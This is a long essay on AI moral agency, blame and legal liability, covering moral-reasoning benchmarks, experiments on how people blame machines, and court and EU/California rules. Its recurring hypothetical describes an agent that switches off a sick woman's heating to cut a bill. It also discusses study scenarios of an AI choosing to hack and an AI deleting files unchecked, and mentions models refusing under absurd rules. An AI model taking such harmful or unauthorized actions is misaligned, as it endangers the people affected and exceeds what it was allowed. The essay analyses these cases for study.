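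This test comes closer to measuring conduct than the others because it records whether a model helps, not just how it judges the rule. Lazar believes the refusals come from the models' later training, not from a lack of ability. If he is right, models can recognize that a rule is absurd and still enforce it. But refusing a request in a chat is much simpler than running a house overnight.

The quality of a model's thinking trace is also a weak predictor of the quality of its final response. Across the 14 models in *MoReBench*, the correlation between the two was 0.47 with a correction for length and 0.21 without it, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

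None of these studies directly compares a model's answers with its actions as an agent. Researchers could first ask the overnight agent's model in a chat whether to switch off the boiler in a house where someone has a weak chest. They could then give the same model control of a simulated boiler, an instruction to cut the bill, and a few hundred family messages, including the one about her chest. Suppose the model answers "leave it on" in 95 of 100 chats but leaves the boiler on in only 60 of 100 simulated nights. The logs could help researchers explain the difference. If the agent never opened the message, it missed the information. If it quoted the message in its plan and then switched off the boiler, it had the information but didn't act on it. The students with psychopathic traits showed a similar split, in that they judged harmful acts much as others did but were more willing to commit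 them.

### Reasoning or reproduced patterns

In a roadmap for testing models, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, or giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, or giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, an obstacle they call the "facsimile problem". According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at the university of co-author Joshua May, models have in effect memorised the tests that experts designed for humans, along with the commentary on them. A good answer to a famous dilemma may therefore show only that the model has memorised material about it.

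Fluent language makes the problem worse for human judges. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that coherent, responsive text gives people the impression of a mind, whether or not there is good evidence of one, much as people see faces in clouds.

The roadmap recommends new questions that a model can't answer from memory. In one example, a man donates sperm for his son's wife to conceive by artificial insemination, which would make the son his own child's half-brother. A model that relied on surface patterns might condemn this as incest. Researchers could also write two nearly identical versions of the question, one in which the father donates secretly and one in which he does so by open agreement, because secrecy matters morally. Stanford's *Moral evaluations* compares this to chess, where two positions can look alike even though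 a change to one pawn completely alters the tactics.

Researchers also need to change details of a case that shouldn't affect the answer. As May points out, deceiving one's spouse is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, but it is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A competent model's judgment should change with the party but not with the day. Porter's test of whether models change their decisions had no such controls.

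The same method would work for the overnight agent. In the original item, an agent told to cut the energy bill can switch off the boiler on a January night, but a message says the old woman at home has a weak chest. The right answer is to leave the heating on.

| Altered version | Right answer |
|---|---|
| The options have letters instead of numbers | Leave it on |
| The message arrived on Tuesday, not Monday | Leave it on |
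| The message says she has been "back at the clinic about her breathing" | Leave it on |
| She is staying with her sister and the house is empty | Switching off is fine |
| The weak chest belongs to a character in a novel, and everyone at home is healthy and has asked for a cold house | Switching off is fine |

A model that always left the heating on would get four of the six versions right, so researchers should give credit only when a model gets all six right. A model that answered at random would then pass one set in 64. The third version detects a model that depends on the words "weak chest", and the last detects one that reacts to those words wherever they appear.

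Even a perfect result wouldn't prove understanding, since a model might have learned subtler patterns than the researchers thought of. But passing many new test sets would make mere imitation a less plausible explanation. The Stanford material raises the question of whether humans could prove their own competence to the same standard. They probably couldn't, but we have other evidence about humans, including how they behave over many years.

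### Several moral outlooks in one model

People with different moral views use the same AI models. Haas and colleagues call this the challenge of moral pluralism and think it requires a new standard for AI systems used worldwide. A model that gives different answers in different cultures may be responding appropriately to cultural differences, or it may have no view of its own and give each user whatever answer seems likely to please.

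Models can argue from incompatible moral theories. In a separate part of *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues told models to reason within one of five theories. The models averaged 65.9 per cent for Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8 per cent for Bentham's utilitarianism, but only 58.0 per cent for Aristotle's ethics of virtue. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small model towards one theory or another. Its choices moved strongly towards utilitarianism or an ethics of duty, depending on the training, even in cases it had not seen. Another language model had picked which choice fitted each theory, so the small model may have learned that model's version of utilitarianism.

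It is fine for a model to argue from several theories, as philosophy teachers do, but teachers also have views of their own that guide what they do outside the classroom. To find out whether models have anything similar, Lazar and two colleagues wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each clearly better than the one below it. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving thousands. Models then chose between each rung and various unrelated statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose higher rungs more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, while one that had not yet been trained to be an assistant scored 10 per cent. Choices between odd pairs of statements are weak evidence about conduct, but they suggest that the models' answers only partly reflect a settled outlook.

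Models can also seem to agree too much. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) finds that models match human judgements when most people agree, but rely on a narrower range of values than people do when people disagree. A model with sensible values may still be unable to work out what they require. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on models' values and neglected this ability. The overnight agent, for example, might value old people's health in every conversation and still fail to work out that this meant leaving the boiler on.

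### What newer results change in Semler's verdict

Semler based her January 2025 verdict largely on studies of GPT-4 and other models of that period. She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: being sensitive to morally relevant features, recognising moral reasons as such, and controlling decisions in light of those reasons.

She accepted that chatbots had some sensitivity, but she wanted them to show it while doing another task. If a user asks for code to break into a website, the model should notice the moral problem even though its task is to write code. The newer tests show that models are good at finding moral features when researchers tell them to look. That is real progress on the weaker ability, but the overnight agent needed to notice moral features during other work, without being told to look.

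Semler bases her case against recognition on how chatbots are trained. Developers train them to give answers that human raters prefer, so she thinks a chatbot avoids sexist remarks because raters would mark it down, and would make such remarks if raters had liked them. She compares it to a man who holds back a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. One could object that children raised by bigots often become bigots, and that how someone acquired a habit doesn't settle what they respond to now. Semler replies that children learn to reflect critically on moral principles as they grow up, and that models trained in this way don't seem able to.

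The test of absurd rules partly supports her view. A model that refuses to help regardless of the rule's merits looks much like the man with the joke. But Claude and Gemini did better than the GPT models, so the problem may come from particular kinds of training rather than from language models in general.

The evidence on moral understanding is the most out of date. Semler cited studies in which models failed at multiplication as the numbers got longer, and gave up correct answers when users raised invalid objections. She inferred that their reasoning was shallow, and she discounted GPT-4's high score on a test of moral development because its training data probably included similar dilemmas. By late 2025, *MoReBench* described Gemini 2.5 Pro as famous for its results in mathematics and coding competitions, so old failures at multiplication are weak evidence about current models. Better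 mathematics isn't evidence of moral understanding either, because scores on the MoReBench benchmark had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics or coding.

Zhu and Lazar's results are more relevant, and they make it hard to argue that models have only minimal competence at identifying what matters in a written dilemma. They don't show that a model can apply an explanation to a similar case, which is one of the abilities Semler requires for understanding. Sets of altered cases would test this ability directly. Control has the least new evidence, and it is the ability the overnight agent most clearly lacked if it understood the message and switched off the boiler anyway.

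## How people assign agency and blame to machines

People blame machines without first testing what the machines can do. Researchers have studied this habit for well over a decade, usually by describing a harm to volunteers and asking how much blame each party deserves. The results give some idea of how the old woman's family, or a jury, would judge the overnight agent.

### Early experiments

*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, is an early study that used a real robot. The researchers introduced 40 undergraduates, one at a time, to a humanoid called Robovie. After some small talk, Robovie offered each student $20 for finding at least seven items in two minutes. Ackerman explains in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that the researchers had rigged the game. Every student found enough items, but Robovie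 insisted they had found only five, and told those who objected that it never made mistakes like that.

In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree, though less than they would a person and more than a vending machine. Because the sample was small, the true figure for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from a half to nearly four-fifths. About 30 per cent thought Robovie had emotions, so at least roughly a third of the students must have held it accountable without believing it had emotions.

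In a 2015 study of moral dilemmas, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people blamed robots more than humans for not making the utilitarian choice (the one that does the most good overall), according to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). Perhaps people forgive a person who can't bring herself to sacrifice one life for several, but expect a robot to choose based on the number of lives saved.

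In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested how an agent's state of mind affects people's judgments of a harmful act. Each of 513 participants read one version of a story in which Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields, uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Participants rated how wrong the action was on a scale from 1 to 7. Whether Jarvis knew explained about 19 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not explain. On the same measure, the kind of agent explained about 0.1 per cent.

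People thought that a robot that knew about the pollution acted about as wrongly as a person who knew. It is less clear whether they blamed it as much. Carro and Lagnado describe the robot as receiving less blame than the human or the company, while *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes all three as receiving similar amounts.

### Whether people grade machine agency

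Carro and Lagnado varied how much an AI system decided for itself in stories where someone hacks into bank accounts and takes money. Participants in Britain and the United States rated, from 0 to 100, how much blame each party deserved. Between 50 and 90 people read each version.

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI to make money by hacking, and it does | 47 | 87 |
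| A person tells an AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| An AI decides by itself to get money, and to do so by hacking | 73 | 49 |
| An AI tells a person to make money by hacking, and the person does | 57 | 87 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

People blamed the AI about 26 points more when it chose to hack, but their blame didn't rise further when it also chose the goal. If people judged an AI's agency by fine degrees, we would expect blame to rise again, and it could have, since a person who chose to hack got 94. The averages better fit a threshold that the AI crosses when it chooses the harmful method. But three levels of autonomy are too few to be confident of this.

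Averages can also hide how individuals answered. If three people in ten gave an AI 100 and the rest gave it 0, the average would be 30, the same as if all ten had given it 30. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, 50 people judged an AI that chose to hack, and its average blame was 78.4. If everyone had answered either 0 or 100, the standard deviation, which measures how far the answers spread around the average, would have been 100 × √(0.784 × 0.216), or about 41. It was 24, so at least two people in five must have chosen a number in between.

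A participant who gives a rating of 60 may think that the AI is partly an agent, that it is a full agent with an excuse, or that the user deserves some of the blame. Or she may just be unsure. Some scales make uncertainty hard to rule out. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) measured responsibility by asking people how far they agreed with a statement, from −100 to 100. Someone who thought there was an even chance that a machine was fully responsible would sensibly answer near the middle.

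The rating scale itself might create the degrees that people report. If researchers asked people to rate on a slider how odd the number 447 is, some might choose less than the maximum, although no odd number is odder than another. People can infer from a slider, or from a question such as "how much blame?", that the answer comes in degrees.

Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American mock jurors two stories each about harm involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a business's files without checking with anyone. The jurors first said whether the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself each had any legally relevant fault, then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the four. Only 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI any fault in either story, and the AI got none in about three-quarters of all the answers. The average share of fault alone would have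 made it look as though jurors in general blamed the AI a little.

However, the question format may also shape the answers, because a yes-or-no question followed by a percentage suggests a threshold with degrees above it. The percentages are also shares of fault, not degrees of agency. One juror gave an AI 20 per cent of the fault for repeating confidential text, explaining that it was up to the company to teach it not to, which is mainly a judgement about the company.

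The best evidence that some people see a machine as something between a technology and a human comes from the interviews about Robovie. About half of the students saw it that way, and half thought of it as a piece of technology. Even this result depends on how the interviewers worded the question. A better test would randomly assign people to answer with a slider, a yes-or-no choice or an open text box, and ask all of them about a hammer as well as an AI agent. If the hammer got 10 out of 100 for blame on the slider but nobody blamed it when asked directly, low slider ratings for the AI agent would be very weak evidence that people partly blame it.

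### Whether blaming the machine spares people

In the main study by Longin and colleagues, 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI system that warned of danger. The system was either on or off, and the car either crashed or narrowly avoided crashing. After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible on a 200-point scale if the system had been on, and rated the system 47 points more responsible. Divided by the spread of the answers, these differences are 0.54 and 0.95, which psychologists usually call medium and large. People still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the system.

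People may see a driver as a little less responsible when any safety device is working, whether or not they blame the device. Longin and colleagues also tested a warning system without AI on 194 people. When the system was switched on, the driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points, but the system's own rating did not rise. The 17-point fall was not statistically significant, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the 28-point fall for the AI system. The larger fall therefore does not necessarily show that the AI took some of the driver's blame.

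Carro and Lagnado's results need similar care. The user's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose to hack, but in that version she had only asked it to make money. She had done less wrong, so her blame would have fallen even if nobody had blamed the AI.

Other comparisons are harder to explain this way. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI that chose to hack as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although she had done nothing different. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests barely changed the AI's ratings but also lowered the user's, even though the new version said that she had left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. They seem to have treated blame as partly a fixed amount to be shared out, as people may do with two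 lodgers who each cut off the heating. But these comparisons use people recruited for different experiments, whose average ages were about 38 and 45 or 46, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

Studies of people who work alongside an AI seem to contradict one another. *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?* (Shank, DeSanti and Maninger, 2019) found that people fault a human who monitors an AI less than a human who acts alone. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people hold a human more responsible when the human's partner is an AI than when it is another person. Its four studies, with 1,801 participants, described a bank employee and a partner who made a lending mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants, without indicating which of them had caused it. Participants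 rated the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the partner was an AI. The effects ranged from small to medium (0.24 to 0.71), and none of the studies was preregistered.

Both findings can be true because they make different comparisons. A loan officer might get 80 points of blame when working alone, 65 with an AI and 50 with a human colleague. Working with the AI would then reduce her blame, but by less than working with the colleague would.

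People also have a motive to blame a machine for what they did themselves. If self-interest biases her judgement, the daughter would blame the overnight agent for the cold house, but if the same thing happened next door, she would blame her neighbour for leaving his agent unsupervised. An and Du cite research by Dong and Bocian (2024) as evidence that people use language models' moral judgements to feel less responsible themselves.

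Nyilasy and colleagues' last study offers a rough check, because some participants imagined being the employee and others judged someone else.

| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility people gave themselves | 45 | 56 |
| Responsibility people gave another employee | 55 | 64 |

People were 8 to 10 points easier on themselves with either partner, which suggests some self-interest bias, but the bias was no greater with the AI. That might change outside a survey, where a loan officer who accepts responsibility for a real loan could lose her job.

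Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign a machine's share of the blame when they can no longer blame the machine. They asked jurors to divide the fault, then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide it again without the AI. In the case of a leaked manuscript, three jurors initially gave the same answer, assigning 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI.

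| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B scaled up the other shares in proportion, so that the victim's 10 out of 85 became 12 out of 100. Juror C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's. In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. In 27 per cent, the victim, the user or both got more than proportional scaling would give them.

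This matters to victims because many courts reduce compensation by the victim's own share of fault. A victim who lost $100,000 would receive $75,000 under Juror C's figures and $90,000 under Juror A's. Someone who first blamed the overnight agent might similarly end up saying that the old woman should have checked the thermostat before bed.

### Abilities, appearance and wording

None of these experiments can show whether blame depends on what machines can really do. Most of them use only a description of a machine. Robovie was a real robot, but a hidden person controlled it, so the students were responding to abilities it did not have.

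The descriptions can at least show which supposed abilities matter to people. People judged Jarvis's action much more wrong when it was described as knowing about the harm, and they blamed the AI much more when it was described as choosing the harmful method. Knowledge and choice are sensible things to care about. Nyilasy and colleagues also found that people held the human more responsible because they saw the AI as less autonomous. The extent to which people thought the AI had a mind did not explain the effect.

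Findings differ on whether people blame an AI more when they think it has a human-like mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that they did in Joo's experiments, which used real cases such as software that gave photographs racist labels. Carro and Lagnado add that, in Joo's work, people then held the humans involved less accountable. But among Nguyen and colleagues' jurors, blame for the AI barely correlated with believing that AI can plan and control itself (0.12) or feel pleasure and pain (0.11). This may be because the jurors answered those questions about the AI systems they used every day, which might have seemed quite unlike the one that deleted the files.

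Longin and colleagues found no difference in how responsible people held a warning system that spoke and one that made the steering wheel vibrate. This is some evidence against the idea that humanlike features attract blame, although reading about a voice has a much weaker effect than hearing one. The word "AI" did seem to matter. People described both the AI and the ordinary system as tools, but only the AI was held more responsible when it was on than when it was off. The word may have led them to assume the system could do more, or it may have made them think of an agent.

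Some studies use wording that strongly hints at an answer. Stuart and Kneer described their robot as one "who can take his own decisions", which sounds more like a person than a machine. According to Time, the robot Robovie told at least one student "I am responsible" when it refused the student a prize. That could have prompted some students to agree.

People can also think highly of a machine's moral abilities without blaming it for anything. In a Moral Turing Test, people judge how a machine's moral answers compare with humans' answers. An and Du cite a modified version by Aharoni and colleagues (2024) as evidence that language models can be more morally persuasive than humans. But someone could find a model's argument for leaving the heating on more persuasive than a philosopher's and still think it absurd to blame the model for turning the heating off.

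To separate the effects of ability and appearance, researchers could use two working agents, one that reliably notices messages about people's health and one that usually misses them. Half of the participants would watch one agent, and half the other, run a simulated house for several nights before it turned off the boiler. In each group, the agent would apologise warmly to some people and give others a plain log. If the apology changed participants' ratings more than the agent's record did, people would be judging mostly by appearance.

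### What the ratings can and cannot show

Experiments like these help predict how people would behave if blaming machines became normal, and how others could exploit that. A company could stress that its product chooses its own methods, or describe it as several components, and expect customers to blame one another less. This might not protect the company directly. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story of the AI that chose to hack, participants saw the developer and the AI as causing the harm about equally. The company could still benefit if people first blamed the AI and later had to reassign that blame, because Nguyen and colleagues' jurors often moved some of it to the user or the victim.

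These predictions are uncertain outside the laboratory. Carro and Lagnado studied only one kind of crime, Nyilasy and colleagues studied mistakes over bank loans, and people who move a slider for a small payment may behave differently on a real jury.

The ratings can't show that anyone is right to blame a machine. Stuart and Kneer accept this, but reply that blame is a social matter and that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. Public opinion can decide whom people treat as blameworthy, but it can also be mistaken, as the students were about Robovie. Most of them held the robot accountable for cheating them out of $20, although the researchers had written the script and a hidden person was carrying it out. Even someone who agreed with Coeckelbergh about going by appearances would presumably want the students to change their minds once they found out.

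Study participants may not use words like "knew" and "responsible" the way philosophers do. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people who say a robot "knew" something might admit, when pressed, that they were speaking loosely. "Responsible" is just as ambiguous. A driver's warning system could be responsible for a crash in the sense that a faulty thermostat is responsible for a cold house. That would explain how people can call the system a tool and still hold it responsible.

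The studies bear on arguments that appeal to how people ordinarily think. Many of Kahn and colleagues' students apparently held a thing without feelings accountable, which seems to refute any defender of the standard view who says that nobody would. The defender could still argue that the students were wrong to hold it accountable.

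## How courts, laws and incident reports have assigned responsibility

Unlike the students who held Robovie accountable, a court has to decide what should happen next. It has to order someone to pay or to stop doing something, and so far that someone has been a person or a company. The reasons judges and legislators give are more useful for studying moral agency than the results, because some concern what the machine is and others concern only who can pay.

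### The airline's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver. A chatbot on the site said that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid about 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights and asked for a partial refund, but the airline refused.

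In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it didn't explain why. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" (the tribunal's phrase, not the airline's) responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

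Air Canada's argument would also have covered human staff, so it had little to do with machines. A clerk who gave Moffatt the same wrong answer over the phone would be a moral agent, but the airline could still be held responsible, because companies commonly have to pay for mistakes their employees make at work. Showing that the chatbot was a moral agent would therefore not have been enough for Air Canada to win the case.

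The tribunal replied that Air Canada's chatbot was just part of its website, and that it made no difference whether information came from the chatbot or a static page. This is a good answer to who should pay, but a weaker description of chatbots, because a static page shows every visitor the same text, while a chatbot may give an answer that nobody at the company has read. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal didn't need to know this to find that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate.

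### Motives in incident reports

When a system fails, the company behind it often describes the failure before any court does, and it can admit that the system made a mistake without settling who is responsible for the result. In Air Canada's first account, an employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline thus attributed the mistake to the chatbot and took on the job of correcting it, but still refused to pay.

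Reports about AI agents are harder to interpret because an agent's behaviour is often easiest to explain by attributing a motive to it. In a report on the old woman's hypothermia, the overnight agent's developer might write that the agent "was trying to" cut the bill and "decided" that the boiler was the quickest way. These words could help engineers repair the agent. They could also be shorthand, as when someone says that a chess program wants to protect its queen. Dung would count their usefulness as evidence of a little goal-directedness, which is far less than moral agency.

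The same report might also say that the developer should never have let the agent control the heating without asking anyone. The developer would then be accepting responsibility, which is consistent with what the report says about the agent's motives. A manager can likewise say that a clerk acted out of spite and that she should have supervised him better. But if the report described only what the agent wanted and never who gave it access to the boiler, it would help the company avoid blame. Readers can't tell from verbs like "wanted" alone whether a company is explaining a failure or excusing itself.

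### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose new EU laws, came closer than the Moffatt decision to treating autonomy as changing a machine's legal position. Parliament thought that the more autonomous robots became, the less people could regard them as simple tools, and that existing rules might not identify who should pay when a robot made its own decision.

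Under the resolution, a robot's trainer should bear more responsibility the greater the robot's autonomy or ability to learn, and the longer its training. The same paragraph adds that responsibility must for now lie with a human and not a robot.

Holding trainers more responsible for more autonomous robots makes sense if they are responsible for creating a risk, since a robot that can do more by itself can also do more damage. Parents, by contrast, usually answer for less of what a son does at 16 than at seven, because he is more independent.

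The resolution would be hard to apply to the overnight agent. Liability under it should be proportional both to the instructions people gave the robot and to the robot's autonomy, but more instructions often mean less autonomy. The daughter's short request left the agent a lot of freedom, whereas twenty pages of forbidden steps would have left it much less. The resolution doesn't explain how to combine the two factors. It also distinguishes between skills that come from training and skills a robot teaches itself, which are hard to separate in a language-model agent that applies what it learned in training to notes it made the night before.

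The more famous proposal, the last of six options that Parliament asked the Commission to consider, was that the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The proposal was about paying for damage, and Parliament described a robot's autonomy as purely technological. Parliament's list of features for a "smart robot" resembles Floridi and Sanders's criteria, since it includes interaction, adaptation and, optionally, learning. But it also includes at least a minor physical support, so the overnight agent, which is only software, might not have qualified.

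More than 150 experts objected in an open letter to the Commission. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reports that they called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and thought science fiction had distorted Parliament's view of robots. By June 2018, the letter had 257 signatories (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). The letter also argued that a robot with legal personality modelled on a human's might also have rights, which would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. This is a good reason not to copy the human model, but a law could give a robot obligations without those rights, as Leibo and colleagues propose for AI agents.

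The letter also argued that electronic personality would free manufacturers from responsibility, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018). *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a blog post from the Brussels university VUB, claims instead that legal personality would strengthen liability. Either could be true, depending on whether a robot's fund added to the manufacturer's liability or replaced it. Another of Parliament's options was to limit the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into a compensation fund. This could have protected them without giving any robot legal personality.

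### Dividing liability by control

The European Parliament changed its mind three years later. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that AI systems don't need legal personality, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. According to the attached draft regulation, any changes to existing law should start by making clear that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". Legislation can settle whether AI systems have legal personality, but not whether they have a conscience.

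The draft placed liability on "operators", the people who control a system's risks by using it or by providing the data and support behind it. Operators of ordinary systems could defend themselves by proving that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and kept it up to date, but not by arguing that the harm came from the system's autonomous activity. The daughter, who left the agent running overnight, would have had trouble proving that she had monitored it.

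When several operators were liable, the draft divided the cost by how much control each had over the risk. Suppose an agent causes €100,000 of harm, and a court finds that its user had 20 per cent of the control and the company running the service had 80 per cent. The victim could claim the full €100,000 from either. If the user paid it, she could recover €80,000 from the company, but if the company had no money, she would bear the whole loss.

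The full cost is divided according to degrees of human control, however autonomous the agent is. Greater autonomy wouldn't give the agent a share, but it might move some of the cost from the user to the company, since the draft says that shaping and updating the algorithms matters more in more autonomous systems.

Neither resolution was a law. By 2022, people expected a separate AI Liability Directive to fill the gaps in existing rules, but Micallef Grimaud (2026) reports in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025.

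### Defective products

The EU has replaced its 1985 directive on defective products. The new directive covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, a date set by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), it treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to show that a defect in the product caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless.

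If the old woman lived in an EU country and the directive covered the agent, she would have to prove that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which seems a reasonable description of an agent that turns off a sick woman's heating in January. She wouldn't have to prove that it understood the message about her weak chest, because the court would consider the public's expectations rather than the agent's reasons. The court would find the agent either defective or not, with no intermediate result for one that had some moral competence.

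Courts applying the directive will consider whether a product's ability to keep learning after deployment makes it unsafe, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Floridi and Sanders argue that learning from experience helps to make a machine an agent. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that a software defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update within its control.

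Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In June, only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that Ireland had still not published a draft, although the government said it would meet the deadline. In Britain, where the law has not changed, the Law Commission opened a consultation on a similar change in October and expects to report in late 2027.

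### California's rule on autonomy

California has addressed the argument about autonomy more directly. AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a way to ensure accountability and mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

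The section only prevents defendants from using an AI's autonomy as an excuse. It doesn't deny that AI can act autonomously, and its definition of AI refers to systems with varying levels of autonomy. Someone who thought the overnight agent was partly to blame could therefore consistently support the law, since blaming the agent wouldn't have to reduce the developer's blame.

Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity. The developer of the overnight agent couldn't argue that it isn't liable because the agent did it, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent turning off the heating in January. The two arguments are similar because an agent's independence often makes it hard to predict. Courts will have to decide when a claim about foreseeability is the forbidden defence in other words.

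The law also allows juries to blame the victim. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors shifted some of the AI's share of fault to the victim or user when they could no longer blame the AI. A real jury might do the same, so preventing a company from blaming its AI doesn't guarantee that the company will pay more.

### Duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents could have legal duties without being legal persons, which is another option between treating them as products and making them legal persons. Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) covers this article and 20 other works on governing AI agents, including one by Lior (2020) that compares the liability of people who use AI to that of employers for their employees. Lior's comparison leaves the human liable for what the AI does, while O'Keefe and colleagues'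 proposal would place some legal duties on the AI itself.

The overnight agent might, for example, have a duty not to endanger the people in the house. When the daughter told it to cut the bill, the duty would limit how it could do so, even though she hadn't mentioned her mother's health. The agent could have this duty without owning property, suing anyone or having a right not to be deleted.

Giving an agent legal duties of its own would make the developer's duty easier to state. Legislators couldn't list every dangerous thing an agent might do with a boiler, a bank account or a car, but they could require developers to build agents that obey rules already written for people. Courts could then judge an agent's conduct by those rules. They would still have to pursue a person or a company, because the agent can't pay compensation and may not mind any penalty, so one could object that the agent's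 duties are only an indirect way of giving duties to the developer.

A machine with such duties would slightly resemble Semler's deontic moral agent, whose acts can be wrong although nobody can hold it responsible for them. But Semler requires intentional action and moral concepts, whereas legislators could impose a duty on anything capable of following it reliably. Breaking a legal duty also isn't always morally wrong, as when someone parks illegally to help an injured cyclist. Giving an agent legal duties therefore wouldn't show that it could do wrong in Semler's sense, but courts would have to start asking whether the agent itself had broken a rule.

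### Legal persons and moral agents

The refusal to make AI systems legal persons is poor evidence that they aren't moral agents. A newborn baby is a legal person but can't do wrong. Roman law treated slaves as property, although they were as capable of right and wrong as their owners. Companies are legal persons, but philosophers disagree about whether they are moral agents. If a parliament made the overnight agent an electronic person, its understanding of cold houses would not change.

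Making humans pay also doesn't show that the machine is blameless. An employer may have to pay for harm that is entirely a clerk's fault. The European and Californian rules could stay unchanged if AI agents became full moral agents, so the rules don't show whether AI agents are already partial ones.

Moffatt received compensation without anyone deciding what the chatbot understood, and the EU directive is meant to make this possible for much more complicated systems. People who fear responsibility gaps sometimes worry both that victims will get nothing and that nobody will deserve blame. Strict liability can provide compensation even when nobody deserves blame.

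The second worry is more serious in criminal law, where guilt often depends on intention. Micallef Grimaud, writing about Malta, describes the need for criminal intent as an obstacle to holding anyone criminally responsible for an act that an AI system caused. If neither the daughter nor the developer meant any harm, both lack the intention that a serious crime against the old woman would require. A court could rely on the agent's own intention instead only if it first found that the agent had one.

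A finding of that kind would be much better evidence than any grant of legal personality that the law had begun to treat machines as moral agents. So would a ruling that the daughter owed less because the agent had understood the message and ignored it. Under the rules described here, what the agent understood can be evidence that a product was unsafe or that a person should have foreseen the harm, but it isn't a ground for holding the agent itself responsible.

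## Whether partial agency brings partial blame or only duties for designers

A court can order a company to pay for the harm its AI agent caused without deciding whether the agent did wrong. The old woman's family may still want to know whom to blame. Suppose the overnight agent has some of the capacities of a moral agent. It understood that the cold could harm her and could have left the boiler on, but gave her health too little weight. The family might conclude that the agent is partly to blame, or that only people and organisations, such as the daughter and the developer, can answer for what happened. Or they might conclude that the agent did wrong without being to blame, and that its ability to do wrong gives the people who make and use it extra duties.

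### The case for blaming the agent in part

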